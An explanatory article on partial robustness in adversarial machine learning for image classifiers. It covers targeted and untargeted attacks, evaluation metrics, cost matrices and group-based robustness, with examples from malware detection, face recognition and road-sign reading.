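# Partial robustness to adversarial attacks: resisting the attacker's chosen label but still misclassifying the input

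## Adversarial examples and the two goals of an attacker

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of labels. It is partially robust if it seldom gives the wrong label an attacker has chosen, but the attacker can still make it give some other wrong label. Partial robustness is a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the field back to spam filters, which researchers had learned to fool by 2004, and to 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to make neural networks mislabel inputs by changing them slightly. Many defences have followed, and most have failed under closer testing, although whether a defence has failed depends partly on which wrong labels the tester counts.

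### A classifier and an altered photograph

Suppose a neural network classifies photographs using ten labels, including dog, cat, horse and frog. Given a photograph x, it computes a raw score z_k(x), called a logit, for each label k and outputs the label with the highest logit, written f(x). For one photograph of a dog, the logits are 7.0 for dog, 5.5 for cat, 4.0 for horse and 1.0 for frog. The difference between two logits is called a margin, so dog leads cat by a margin of 1.5 and frog by 6.0. The network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered photographs it labels correctly.

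An adversarial example is a copy x' of an input x that differs only slightly from x and gets a wrong label. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the difference. For images, it usually caps the change at every pixel. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8, and a person looking at an altered photo of a dog still sees a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that real attackers do not obey such a limit, but defends it as a minimum test because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

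The budget is one part of a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. The attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send it images and see its outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against a white-box attacker, because a defence that works in that case also works against a black-box attacker, while one that works against a black-box attacker may fail against a white-box one.

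### How the attack runs, and how developers train against it

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from "dog". The gradient of L gives the direction in which to change the pixels so that the loss rises fastest. The attacker takes a small step that way, pulls back any pixel that has moved further than ε, and repeats, perhaps a thousand times. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write one step as

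x_(i+1) = Proj( x_i + α · normalize(∇L(x_i, y)) )

where y is the true label, α sets the length of the step and Proj returns the image to the budget. An attacker who wants "frog" swaps in a loss that rewards frog; the choice of loss can decide whether an attack works at all.

Adversarial training runs this attack inside the training loop. The developer attacks the current network, adjusts its weights θ so that it labels the attacked images correctly, and goes round again. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, give the objective as

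min over θ of the average of [ max over x' within ε of L(x', y; θ) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. NIST counts adversarial training among the three kinds of defence that have held up. The others are randomised smoothing, which takes the network's most likely answer under random noise, and formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of the network's outputs. Adversarial training takes extra computing time and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

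Adversarial training also leaves many inputs open to attack. Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with ten labels. The network's clean accuracy was 92.44%, but its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was at most 67.25%. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. No attack tries every change, so an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack can lower.

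The bound can be far too high when a defence masks gradients, which means making them so uninformative that PGD fails even though adversarial examples are as plentiful as before. Tramèr and colleagues found this in k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, which makes the output change abruptly under tiny changes to the input. When they ran PGD using a smoothed gradient estimated from 20,000 small perturbations of the image, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

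An attacker can get around masked gradients with a transfer attack, building the altered image on a substitute network and then trying it on the defended one. This also suits an attacker with no inside knowledge of the defended network. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon note in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that examples aimed at a chosen label tend to transfer between networks less often than examples that merely cause an error. A defence that seems to block chosen labels well in a transfer test may therefore do so because the attacker knows too little about the network.

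### Two goals and the relation between them

An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x') ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x') = t, where t is a wrong label the attacker chose in advance. In both cases, x' must stay within the budget.

An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong label's logit exceeds dog's. If the attacker has chosen frog, frog's logit has to exceed those of dog, cat, horse and every other label. In the example, the untargeted attacker has to close a margin of 1.5. The targeted attacker has to close a margin of 6.0, and fails if cat ends up with the highest logit.

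The condition f(x') ≠ y compares the network's prediction for the altered image with the true label of the original photograph. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, describe two alternatives from the literature. One requires only that the prediction change, f(x') ≠ f(x), whether or not it was originally right. The other compares the prediction with the true label of the altered image. The definitions differ if the network was already wrong about x, or if the change is so large that the picture no longer shows a dog. For accurate classifiers and small budgets, they are nearly equivalent.

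Now write H(t) for the set of altered images within the budget that the network labels t, and E for the set of those that it labels anything but dog. The network gives each image exactly one label. An image in E therefore has some wrong label t and belongs to H(t), and an image in any H(t) with t ≠ y belongs to E. So

E = the union of H(t) over all labels t ≠ y

With ten labels, E consists of nine sets that do not overlap. An untargeted attack amounts to nine targeted attacks with the successes pooled.

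Pooling targeted runs often helps because real search methods miss some adversarial examples. With a perfect search method, it would gain nothing over a single untargeted run. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared single-goal and pooled versions of two attacks, aiming the pooled version at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores. The pooled version gave the lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons for one attack and 29 of 32 for the other. Nine labels cover every wrong label in CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each image.

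The same pattern appeared in 2026, with a smaller gap. On the CIFAR-10 network described above, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured 70.28% and 68.23% accuracy under two ordinary untargeted attacks and 67.29% under the targeted version. The targeted version took about seven times as long. Their own improved untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 67.44% in the same time as the ordinary untargeted attacks.

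In these comparisons, "targeted" means that the attacker searches for an input the model will label t, but the score counts every wrong label. An evaluation that counts only the images labelled t measures how often the attacker gets the chosen label, even if it runs the same code. Readers of a claim about "targeted attacks" need to know which of the two the evaluators counted.

The union also fixes how the necessary changes compare in size. Let D(t) be the smallest change that produces label t, and D the smallest change that produces any error. Then D is the minimum of D(t) over all wrong labels. (*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) gives the name "pointwise robustness" to the smallest change that alters the network's answer, which is D whenever the network starts out correct.) For a given photograph and target, an attacker can cause an error but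 cannot get the chosen label exactly when

D ≤ ε < D(t)

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the width of that window on images reduced to a series of sizes, using both ordinary and robustness-enhanced networks. Forcing a particular label took only modestly more distortion than causing any error, and the gap was smaller for larger images. They also give a geometric argument for this, though they call its assumptions questionable for real data. They measured the overall size of a change, not the largest change at any pixel, so their figures do not carry over directly to a budget of 8/255. The results still suggest that a defence that blocks the chosen label at one budget may fail to block it at a slightly larger one.

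### Stronger attack, weaker defence

Every H(t) lies inside E, so an attacker who gets "frog" has also caused an error. An attack that can hit a chosen label is therefore stronger than one that can only cause errors. A defence that stops only chosen labels is weaker than one that stops all errors, because ruling out all errors also rules out "frog", while ruling out only "frog" leaves eight other wrong labels open. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019) describes untargeted attacks as "easier to mount, but harder to defend". *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) states the claim about defences as a formal proposition.

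Tramèr and colleagues observe that papers proposing an attack mostly report targeted results, while papers proposing a defence mostly report untargeted ones. This is good practice because each kind of paper then reports the result that is harder for it to achieve. Reporting only targeted results for a defence is a weaker test, since targeted attacks are easier to resist.

How much easier depends on the number of labels. Evaluators often draw the target for each image uniformly from all the wrong labels, as Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, did; such a label is a random target. Let K be the number of labels. Let e be the share of images for which some error lies within the budget, and h the share of all pairs of an image and a wrong label for which that label lies within it. Then

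h ≤ e ≤ (K − 1) · h

The left side holds because a reachable target is also a reachable error. The right side holds because an image with any reachable error has at least one reachable label among its K − 1 wrong ones, so a random wrong label is reachable for that image with probability at least 1/(K − 1). With ten labels, h = 5% allows e to be as high as 45%. With a thousand labels, if every image had exactly one reachable wrong label, an attacker could cause an error on every image, yet a perfect attack on random targets would succeed only about once in 999 tries. An actual attack may also miss reachable targets, so a low measured success rate is even weaker evidence of a low e than a low h would be.

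With two labels, h equals e. A detector that can output only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" has one wrong label for each image, so any error produces the label the attacker wants. Partial robustness therefore requires at least three labels.

### Measuring partial robustness, and what to call it

Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 images, each with a random target. The network gives 30 of them the attacker's label, a target hit rate of 3%. Another 250 are other errors, with labels that are neither correct nor the target. The remaining 720 are still classified correctly, so accuracy under targeted attack is 72%. This is not a usable estimate of robust accuracy, because the attacker used the whole budget to steer each image towards one label. If the same attacker accepted any wrong label, it might leave only 400 images correct, and robust accuracy would then be at most 40%. A network with these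 invented figures would be partially robust, because the attacker seldom gets the chosen label but often causes an error.

"Partial robustness" is not a settled technical term for this behaviour, and the words can have another sense. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, write that most of the defences they studied did not increase robustness "even partially", meaning not at all. The closest formal notion is probably what Kawamoto calls targeted robustness, which limits the probability of one specified wrong label and puts no separate limit on the others. Names for the attacks vary too. eCampusOntario's *Common Terms*, a page of an online textbook, gives "error-specific" as a synonym for "targeted", and Carlini and colleagues list "source-target misclassification" as another.

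Some attackers have a goal that fits neither definition. An attacker who wants the dog classified as a farm animal would accept "horse" or "deer" but not "cat" or "frog". Bauer, Reiter and Sharif (2023) found that the usual targeted and untargeted measures do not accurately reflect a network's resistance to attackers who want to move images from one set of classes into another, and defined a separate measure for such attacks, group-based robustness.

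## Deciding which wrong answers count as failures

An attacker may find only some wrong labels useful, accepting "horse" or "deer" but not "cat", for example. Anyone who tests a defence has to make a similar distinction before running an attack, by listing which errors would harm the people who rely on the classifier and which would help the attacker. The two lists often differ. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a stated threat model, a claim about a defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The lists matter especially for a partially robust classifier because it will still make many errors under attack, and whether those errors matter depends on what the classifier is used for.

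### Malware, faces and road signs

A malware detector sorts programs into malicious and benign, and an attacker wants it to pass a malicious program as benign. Carlini and colleagues note that defenders may care only about this error, and not about benign programs flagged as malware. They add that the attacker's changes to the program need not be small, as long as it still does its damage.

When a malware detector has only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks on the same program are equivalent, but a score that combines missed malware with false alarms can still mislead. Suppose an evaluator attacks 500 malicious and 500 benign programs, and gets the detector to pass 100 of the malicious ones and flag 300 of the benign ones. Accuracy under attack is 60%, so 40% of the attacks succeed overall, but an attacker who wants to spread malware succeeds only 20% of the time.

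Now suppose the detector has ten labels, one for benign programs and nine for families of malware. If it mistakes ransomware for spyware, it still blocks the program, but the mistake counts as a failure in an untargeted evaluation. A targeted attack that picks a wrong label at random would aim for "benign" on only about one malicious program in nine. The test that fits this threat is a targeted attack that always aims for "benign". If the detector withstands that attack and the owner responds to every family in the same way, partial robustness is enough, even if an attacker can make the detector name the wrong family.

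Both of the standard goals occur in face recognition. An impersonator wants the system to identify them as a particular person, such as the owner of a locked laptop. An evader wants only to avoid recognition. *FACESEC* (2021) gives the example of a terrorist trying to get past a biometric security check, while *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) points out that people may also use evasion to protect their privacy from excessive surveillance. In that case, the error harms the system's operator and helps the person in front of the camera.

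In 2023, NIST tested impersonation and evasion separately when it evaluated software for detecting masks and other physical disguises. According to ID Tech Wire's *Aware Outperforms in NIST's FATE Presentation Attack Program*, NIST tested all 82 submitted algorithms on impersonation but only 27 on evasion, so a buyer has much less evidence about evasion.

A tester also cannot infer one result from the other. The classifier in the dog example gives each image exactly one label, so an attacker who gets "frog" has also avoided "dog". *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that deployed face recognition works differently. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system declares a match if the lists for two faces are closer than some threshold. One altered photograph can therefore match both the victim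 and the attacker.

Zhou and colleagues built impersonation images on one network and tested them on others. On average, 25.6% of the images matched the victim. Fewer stopped matching the attacker, 2.2% on one network and 18.2% on another, so an attacker might pass as the victim and still be recognized as themselves. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) therefore describes the attacker's goal with two sets, one of identities to match and one of identities to avoid.

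*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) distinguishes four goals for an attack on road-sign recognition: hiding a sign, making a sign appear where there is none, causing any wrong reading, and causing one chosen wrong reading. An attacker may also accept any of several wrong readings. In *Group-based Robustness*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023) imagine an attacker who wants cars to slow down so abruptly that the cars behind run into them. If the real sign sets a limit of 120 km/h, seven wrong readings would serve this goal: stop, no entry, no vehicles, or a limit of 20, 30, 50 or 60. If the real limit is 20, only the first three would, because they demand an immediate stop. The dataset has 43 types of sign, so for the 120 sign, any of 42 wrong readings would count as a success for an untargeted attack, but only one would for a targeted attack.

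For the people in the car, failures also include misreading a speed limit of 30 as 120, an error that is no use to an attacker who wants cars to brake and pile up. Carlini and colleagues doubt that real attackers have much financial motive to harm self-driving cars, but they still see a use for worst-case tests because a system that withstands a determined attacker is unlikely to fail through unforeseen chance events.

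The harm also depends on what the car does with a reading. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the detector every time it could register the sign, while an attacker who wants to fake one has to fool it only once. If the detector has ten chances to register a sign and the outcomes are independent, an attack that hides the sign with probability 0.8 each time succeeds overall with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. A fake sign that fools the detector with probability 0.2 each time succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. An evaluator who counted wrong answers one image at a time would wrongly rank the hiding attack above the fake sign.

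Wang and colleagues tested published hiding attacks on four car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute network and car, although they could work every time against certain functions. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

### Integrity and availability

Security engineers sort attacks by what they damage. An attack on integrity makes a system give wrong output, and an attack on availability stops people from using the system when they need it. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, whose current edition dates from March 2025, does not use this distinction to separate targeted attacks from untargeted ones, although an untargeted attack might seem to damage availability rather than integrity because it only makes the classifier unreliable.

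NIST defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that forces a system to perform badly at its intended task and to produce predictions that suit the attacker. Altering an input to get a wrong label meets this definition whether the attacker is targeted or untargeted, because any wrong label suits an untargeted attacker.

In the same taxonomy, an availability breakdown disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to the system. One example is an energy-latency attack, in which the attacker sends inputs that make the model use far more time and power than usual. Another is poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model gets worse on everyone's inputs. Researchers showed this on spam filters by planting spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. Filters trained on it blocked more legitimate mail, and a filter that does this often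 enough is useless. This attacker's goal is to cause false alarms, which a malware defender might ignore.

A sticker on a road sign affects every passing car, but it is an attack on integrity rather than availability because each car still gets a prompt answer, which is wrong. The same applies to the errors that remain when a classifier resists an attacker's chosen labels. If an attacker can cause these errors by altering an input, they are integrity violations, and the developer has to argue separately that they do little harm.

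NIST's examples suggest that real attackers have varied goals. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks by people trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. They used masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers wanted a single label, "not phishing", and had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of running an optimisation such as PGD.

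### When any label from a set will do

Group-based robustness is the measure that Lin and colleagues, Bauer, Reiter and Sharif among them, propose for attackers like the one on the road. The evaluator picks a set S of true labels that the attacker can start from. For each label s in S, the evaluator also lists the set T_s of wrong labels that would serve the attacker. An attack on an input with true label s succeeds if

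f(x') ∈ T_s

and group-based robustness is the probability that the attack fails on an input drawn from the classes in S. If T_s holds one label, this is robustness to a targeted attack. If T_s holds every wrong label, it is robustness to an untargeted one. For any given photograph, a group attack is at least as easy as a targeted attack on one member of T_s, and at most as easy as an untargeted attack.

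The formal definition also covers goals that involve several inputs. In one example, a bank vault opens only if the face recognition system identifies three different members of staff. A gang of burglars can choose who impersonates whom, but success depends on the combination of identities, so no score that treats each photograph separately measures the risk to the vault.

To measure the simpler, one-input version, Lin and colleagues run one targeted attack for each label in T_s and pool the successes. This is thorough but slow. With 50 target labels on ImageNet, it took about 280 seconds for ten images, against less than six for a single targeted run. Picking one label at random from T_s is as fast as a single run but finds far fewer successes. Their compromise is a loss that the attacker drives down to zero:

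L = Σ over i ∉ T_s of max(0, z_i + δ − max over t ∈ T_s of z_t)

Here z is a logit and δ is a tiny positive number. The loss is zero exactly when at least one label in T_s has a higher logit than every label outside T_s. On ImageNet, this loss and a variant of it found 7 to 42 times as many successes as the random pick, in about the same time. They found 62% to 115% as many as the exhaustive search.

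In the road-sign experiments, Lin and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of several networks, with identical data and settings but different random starting weights. Copies with similar clean accuracy, targeted robustness and untargeted robustness could differ widely in group-based robustness, which correlated only weakly with each of the other three measures, mostly between −0.4 and 0.4. The design probably explains part of this weakness, because copies of one network have similar scores on the standard measures, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. The result is good evidence that a developer cannot use the standard scores to choose between near-identical models. It is weaker evidence about how well those scores compare two very different defences.

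On faces and on ImageNet, the same network's group-based robustness varied widely with the choice of S and T, and the targeted or untargeted score sometimes lay outside the whole range. (ImageNet's objects stood in for people here, because the researchers could not find or train a good robust face recogniser for more than 60 identities.)

They also trained a defence for the bank that aimed only for partial robustness. The bank loses nothing if the system mistakes one burglar, Eve, for another, Mallory, so on attacked photographs the training penalised only staff labels. Robustness rose from 0.25 under an existing defence to 0.89 for one choice of five burglars and five staff, and from 0.84 to 0.97 for another. Average accuracy on clean photographs stayed about the same.

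The bank's list of harmful errors leaves out errors that affect some people. If Mallory were an innocent customer, she might object to the system placing her at the scene. Lin and colleagues point out a way to cheat the measure. A sign reader that never outputs "stop" cannot wrongly output "stop" under attack, and it loses little average accuracy if stop signs are rare. The researchers therefore report clean accuracy on the target classes separately. In the bank experiment with the largest gain, this accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.92, a difference of one photograph in a test set with 38 pictures of staff.

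### Near misses

ImageNet has 130 labels for dogs and their relatives. An untargeted attack on a photograph of one breed succeeds if the network classifies it as another, a mistake many people would make without any attack. If most successful untargeted attacks cause mistakes like this, an untargeted score makes a defence look worse than it is.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) measured how common such errors are. They took 19,025 photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly, and used PGD and another standard attack to push each photograph towards a chosen label on one network. They then showed the altered photographs to the other networks and found 289,244 cases in which a network gave a label that was neither correct nor the chosen one. This report calls these "other errors", and partial robustness does not prevent them.

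In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong label was among the network's top five labels for the unaltered photograph. The correct label ranked first, so these errors fell on only four of the 999 possible wrong labels for each photograph. Of the 53,294 examples made from canine photographs, 84.6% received another canine label. The size of the canine group partly explains this, since a label drawn at random from the 999 wrong ones would be canine 12.9% of the time. Size explains much less for cats, which have only 13 labels. For cat photographs, 51.3% of the errors stayed within the group, compared with 1.2% for a random draw.

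Ozbulak and colleagues call many of these errors plausible misclassifications. They ask whether an attack that makes a model mistake one brown dog breed for another should count as much as a misread road sign that leads to a fatal accident. If not, there is a case for discounting some untargeted errors. Several teams have in effect done this by testing ImageNet defences against attacks whose target labels are drawn at random from all ImageNet classes, since such labels seldom resemble the correct one.

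The figures are dated, since they come from undefended networks of 2021 and earlier. The PGD attack also had a budget of 38/255, almost five times the 8/255 common on small images. The figures show which classes a second network assigned when attacks missed their target, without measuring what an attacker with full knowledge of that network could have achieved. An attacker who wanted a dog classified as something other than a dog might succeed far more often than the 15.4% of canine cases in which this happened.

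A bigger difficulty is that confusing two similar classes can still be harmful. Speed limit signs for 60 and 120 km/h are the same kind of sign and look much alike, but confusing them is one of the errors an attacker on the road wants to cause. Every successful face impersonation mistakes one human face for another, so grouping labels by kind would make it a near miss. Mistaking a poisonous mushroom for its edible lookalike would also count as a near miss, though someone could eat it.

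When near misses are harmless, the evaluator can say so and give them a low weight. A table could list all errors beside the errors that leave the category, so that a reader who disagrees with the grouping could recalculate the total. A targeted attack on random labels does not allow this, because the search steers away from near misses and the target hit rate leaves out any that still occur. The evaluator has in effect given zero weight, without stating it, to near misses and to every serious error other than the randomly drawn label.

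### Scoring with a cost matrix

A cost matrix states the weights openly. It has a row for each true label y and a column for each label k that the classifier might give, and the entry c(y, k) is the harm done when the classifier gives k for y. Correct answers cost nothing. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness in general as the average, over inputs, of the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget. With the matrix in place of the loss, this becomes

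average over (x, y) of [ max over x' within ε of c(y, f(x')) ]

The scores already described are special cases. An untargeted score has a 1 in every off-diagonal cell, a targeted score has a 1 in only one cell per row, and a group-based score has a 1 in the cells that belong to T_s. Developers can also train or certify a network against such a matrix.

In a hypothetical example, a sign reader has the labels stop, 30 km/h and 50 km/h, and its operator most fears a missed stop sign. A false stop, which makes the car brake for no reason, is less serious, and confusing 30 with 50 km/h is minor.

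| True sign | Read as stop | Read as 30 | Read as 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An evaluator attacks two defended networks, A and B, using 100 photographs of each sign. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that an attacker can make either network give each photograph at most one wrong label, and that the evaluator finds every such error.

| Error | Cost of each | Defence A | Defence B |
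|---|---|---|---|
| Stop read as 30 or 50 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 30 or 50 read as stop | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 read as 50 | 1 | 45 | 15 |
| 50 read as 30 | 1 | 40 | 15 |
| All errors | | 95 | 60 |
| Total cost | | 155 | 270 |

If every error counts the same, B does better, with 60 errors against A's 95 and a robust accuracy of 80% against 68%. Under the operator's weights, A has the lower error total, 155 against 270, because most of its errors carry little weight.

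Now suppose the signs showing 30 stand outside schools, and the operator raises the penalty for reading 30 as 50 from 1 to 6. Defence A makes this error 45 times, so its total rises by 225 to 380. Defence B makes it 15 times, so its total rises by 75 to 345. B again has the lower total, although neither network has changed. The totals are equal when the penalty is about 4.8, so the operator only needs to judge whether the right penalty is above or below that.

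Re-weighting old counts works here only because each photograph has at most one reachable wrong label. If an attacker can get a photograph of a 30 sign classified as either "stop" or "50", the worst case is "stop" under the original costs, at 4, but "50" under the school costs, at 6. An evaluator who recorded only "stop" would have to run the attack again. Running a separate targeted attack for each wrong label, and keeping all the results, would let the evaluator recalculate the cost for any matrix.

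## Counting target hits, other errors and correct answers

To fill in a cost matrix, an evaluator needs to know which label the network gave each attacked input, but many papers report only one number, a "success rate" or an "accuracy". An attack aimed at chosen labels can produce target hits, other errors and correct answers. Their shares add up to 100%, so a reader needs two of them to work out the third.

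### A turtle and a baseball

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) counted all three outcomes for two 3D-printed objects, a turtle and a baseball. They chose a random target label for each, "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball, and computed a surface pattern meant to make an ImageNet network give that label.

A camera may see a solid object from any side and in any light, so a pattern that works in one picture may fail in the next. The researchers therefore searched for a pattern x' that worked on average over many simulated views v, by maximising

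average over v of [ log P(target | v(x')) − λ · distance(v(x'), v(x)) ]

Here x is the object's original pattern, x' is the new pattern, and v(x') is a simulated photograph of the object with the new pattern. P is the probability that the network gives the target label, and λ sets the penalty for a visible change. The views varied in angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, and also in colour, because 3D printers reproduce colours inaccurately.

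The network had correctly classified printed copies with the original patterns every time. The researchers then took 100 photographs of each altered object from many viewpoints. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, incorrectly as something else in 16, and correctly in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59, incorrectly as something else in 31, and correctly in 10.

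The attack on the baseball succeeded in 59 of the 100 photographs, but the network also mislabeled about three-quarters of the other 41, so the attack's success rate understates how often the network was wrong. Of the 18 turtle photographs in which the attack failed, the network mislabeled 16, even though the researchers accepted any of ImageNet's five turtle labels as correct.

Many of the misses were close to the target. After "rifle", the network's most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and it often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". An attacker who wanted the turtle to pass for a weapon would be satisfied with "revolver", but the target hit rate counts it as a failure. In the tests by Ozbulak and colleagues, where the attacker had developed the attack on a different network, most errors were instead close to the correct label.

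The researchers also ran larger tests in simulation. On 1,000 flat images, the average target hit rate was 96.4% and accuracy was 0.9%, leaving 2.7% for other errors. On 200 simulated solid objects, the hit rate was 83.4% and accuracy was 1.1%, leaving 15.5% for other errors. The attacker got the chosen label less often with solid objects, but the network gave the right label about as rarely as it did with flat images.

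These results are historical, and the network had no defence. The hit rate also means something slightly different here, because each printed object is a single attack photographed 100 times, whereas most evaluations attack each image separately.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Clean accuracy is measured with no attack. After a targeted attack, an evaluator can report either the target hit rate or the accuracy under targeted attack, and the two add up to 100% only if there are no other errors. Accuracy under untargeted attack is measured in a separate run, and is the only one of these four measures that reasonably estimates robust accuracy.

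A defence can do very well on one of these numbers and badly on the others. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes an attack that adds the same pattern to every image, with a budget of 32/255. The attacker builds the pattern using CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, and needs no access to the network under attack. On ImageNet, the target label was "hen". The paper tests three defences that need no retraining. DiffPure adds noise to an image and removes it with an image-generating model, IG-Defense adjusts the activity of important neurons, and TPAP applies a small change to cancel the attacker's.

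The table gives the ImageNet results for each defence. The paper reports the hit rate and accuracy, and the other errors make up the rest.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Target hits | Other errors | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 64.8% | 18.7% | 53.9% | 27.4% |
| IG-Defense | 52.3% | 11.2% | 57.5% | 31.3% |
| TPAP | 32.4% | 0.6% | 94.2% | 5.2% |

Without a defence, the hit rates were between 70.6% and 83.4%. TPAP has by far the best hit rate of the three, cutting hits from 70.6% to 0.6%, but the worst accuracy under attack. Its accuracy was slightly lower than that of the same network with no defence, which labelled 7.5% of the attacked images correctly. The attack did not cause all of TPAP's errors, because the network with the defence on also mislabelled 67.6% of unaltered images. A table of results therefore needs to include clean accuracy as well.

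The same paper attacks several adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, with "ship" as the target label. Two of them, trained with methods called IKL and APL, labelled almost the same share of attacked images correctly, 62.2% and 62.8% respectively, but their hit rates were 23.1% and 14.7%. If the hit rates and the correct shares refer to the same images, the APL network made more other errors, 22.5% against 14.7% for the IKL network.

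Papers also name these measures inconsistently. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, "attack success rate" means the target hit rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar images, uses "fooling rate" for the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack turns into errors of any kind. It notes that other papers have called this the "attack success rate" or "error rate". If an attack success rate of 15% counts all errors, the network gave the correct label 85% of the time, but if it counts only target hits, the network may hardly ever have been correct.

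Papers also divide by different totals. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) divides by the whole dataset, so an input that the network got wrong before the attack usually counts as an untargeted success. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues divide by the inputs that the network got right at first. Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an untargeted attack on those 800 leaves 400 correct. If the other 200 stay wrong, the success rate is 60% by the first method and 50% by the second. To convert the second into accuracy, one needs the clean accuracy:

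accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

*RobustBlack* (2024) points out that success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% for a network with perfect clean accuracy. This holds only if the attack finds every error.

The target hit rate also depends on which images are included in the total. A tenth of CIFAR-10 images show ships, so if an evaluator aims every image at "ship", a network unaffected by the attack would still have a hit rate of about 10%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid this by leaving out images that belong to the target class or that the network already assigns to it.

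Some evaluators count the results of one attack in two ways. Springer and colleagues altered 1,000 images, aiming each at a chosen label, and counted both the target hits and all wrong labels. The second count includes errors that miss the target, but it does not replace an untargeted attack, because the attacker was still steering each image towards one label.

### What a hit rate implies about robust accuracy

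A target hit rate does put limits on the untargeted error rate, at least for an ideal attacker, who finds every adversarial example within the budget. Suppose that a network has K labels and initially gets every input right. Let e again be the share of inputs for which some wrong label is within reach, so that robust accuracy is 1 − e. Among those inputs, let m be the average number of wrong labels within reach. The ideal attacker's hit rate on random targets is then

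p = e · m / (K − 1)

Since m lies between 1 and K − 1, the limits on e are the same as before:

p ≤ e ≤ (K − 1) · p

The lower limit applies when every wrong label is within reach of each vulnerable input, and the upper limit when each has only one.

With ten labels, a hit rate of 0.5% means that the untargeted error rate is at most 9 × 0.5%, or 4.5%. With 1,000 labels, the upper limit is 499.5%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. For the hit rate alone to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, it would have to be about 1.1% or lower with ten labels and about 0.01% or lower with 1,000.

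Suppose an evaluator attacks 100 ImageNet photographs. For 60 of them, the attacker can reach five of the 999 wrong labels, and for the other 40, none. The hit rate on random targets is

p = 0.6 × 5/999 ≈ 0.3%

An attacker who accepts any wrong label succeeds on all 60, so robust accuracy is 40%. Someone who reported only the hit rate could truthfully say that 99.7% of targeted attacks failed.

With 1,000 labels, a hit rate of 0.3% is compatible with almost any robust accuracy, because the hit rate doesn't depend on how those 300 reachable pairs of photograph and label are spread across the photographs. Robust accuracy would be zero if every photograph had three reachable labels, and 99% if one photograph had all 300.

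Sampling error is also a problem, because evaluators usually try one random target per image. If 1,000 such attacks produce no hits, the true hit rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With ten labels, that would still limit the error rate to 2.7%. With 1,000 labels, the evaluator would need about 30,000 attacks with no hits to show that the hit rate is below 0.01%, and the attacker would have to be ideal. Finding out how often the network can be wrong takes much less computation with an untargeted attack.

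### Easy, random and hard targets

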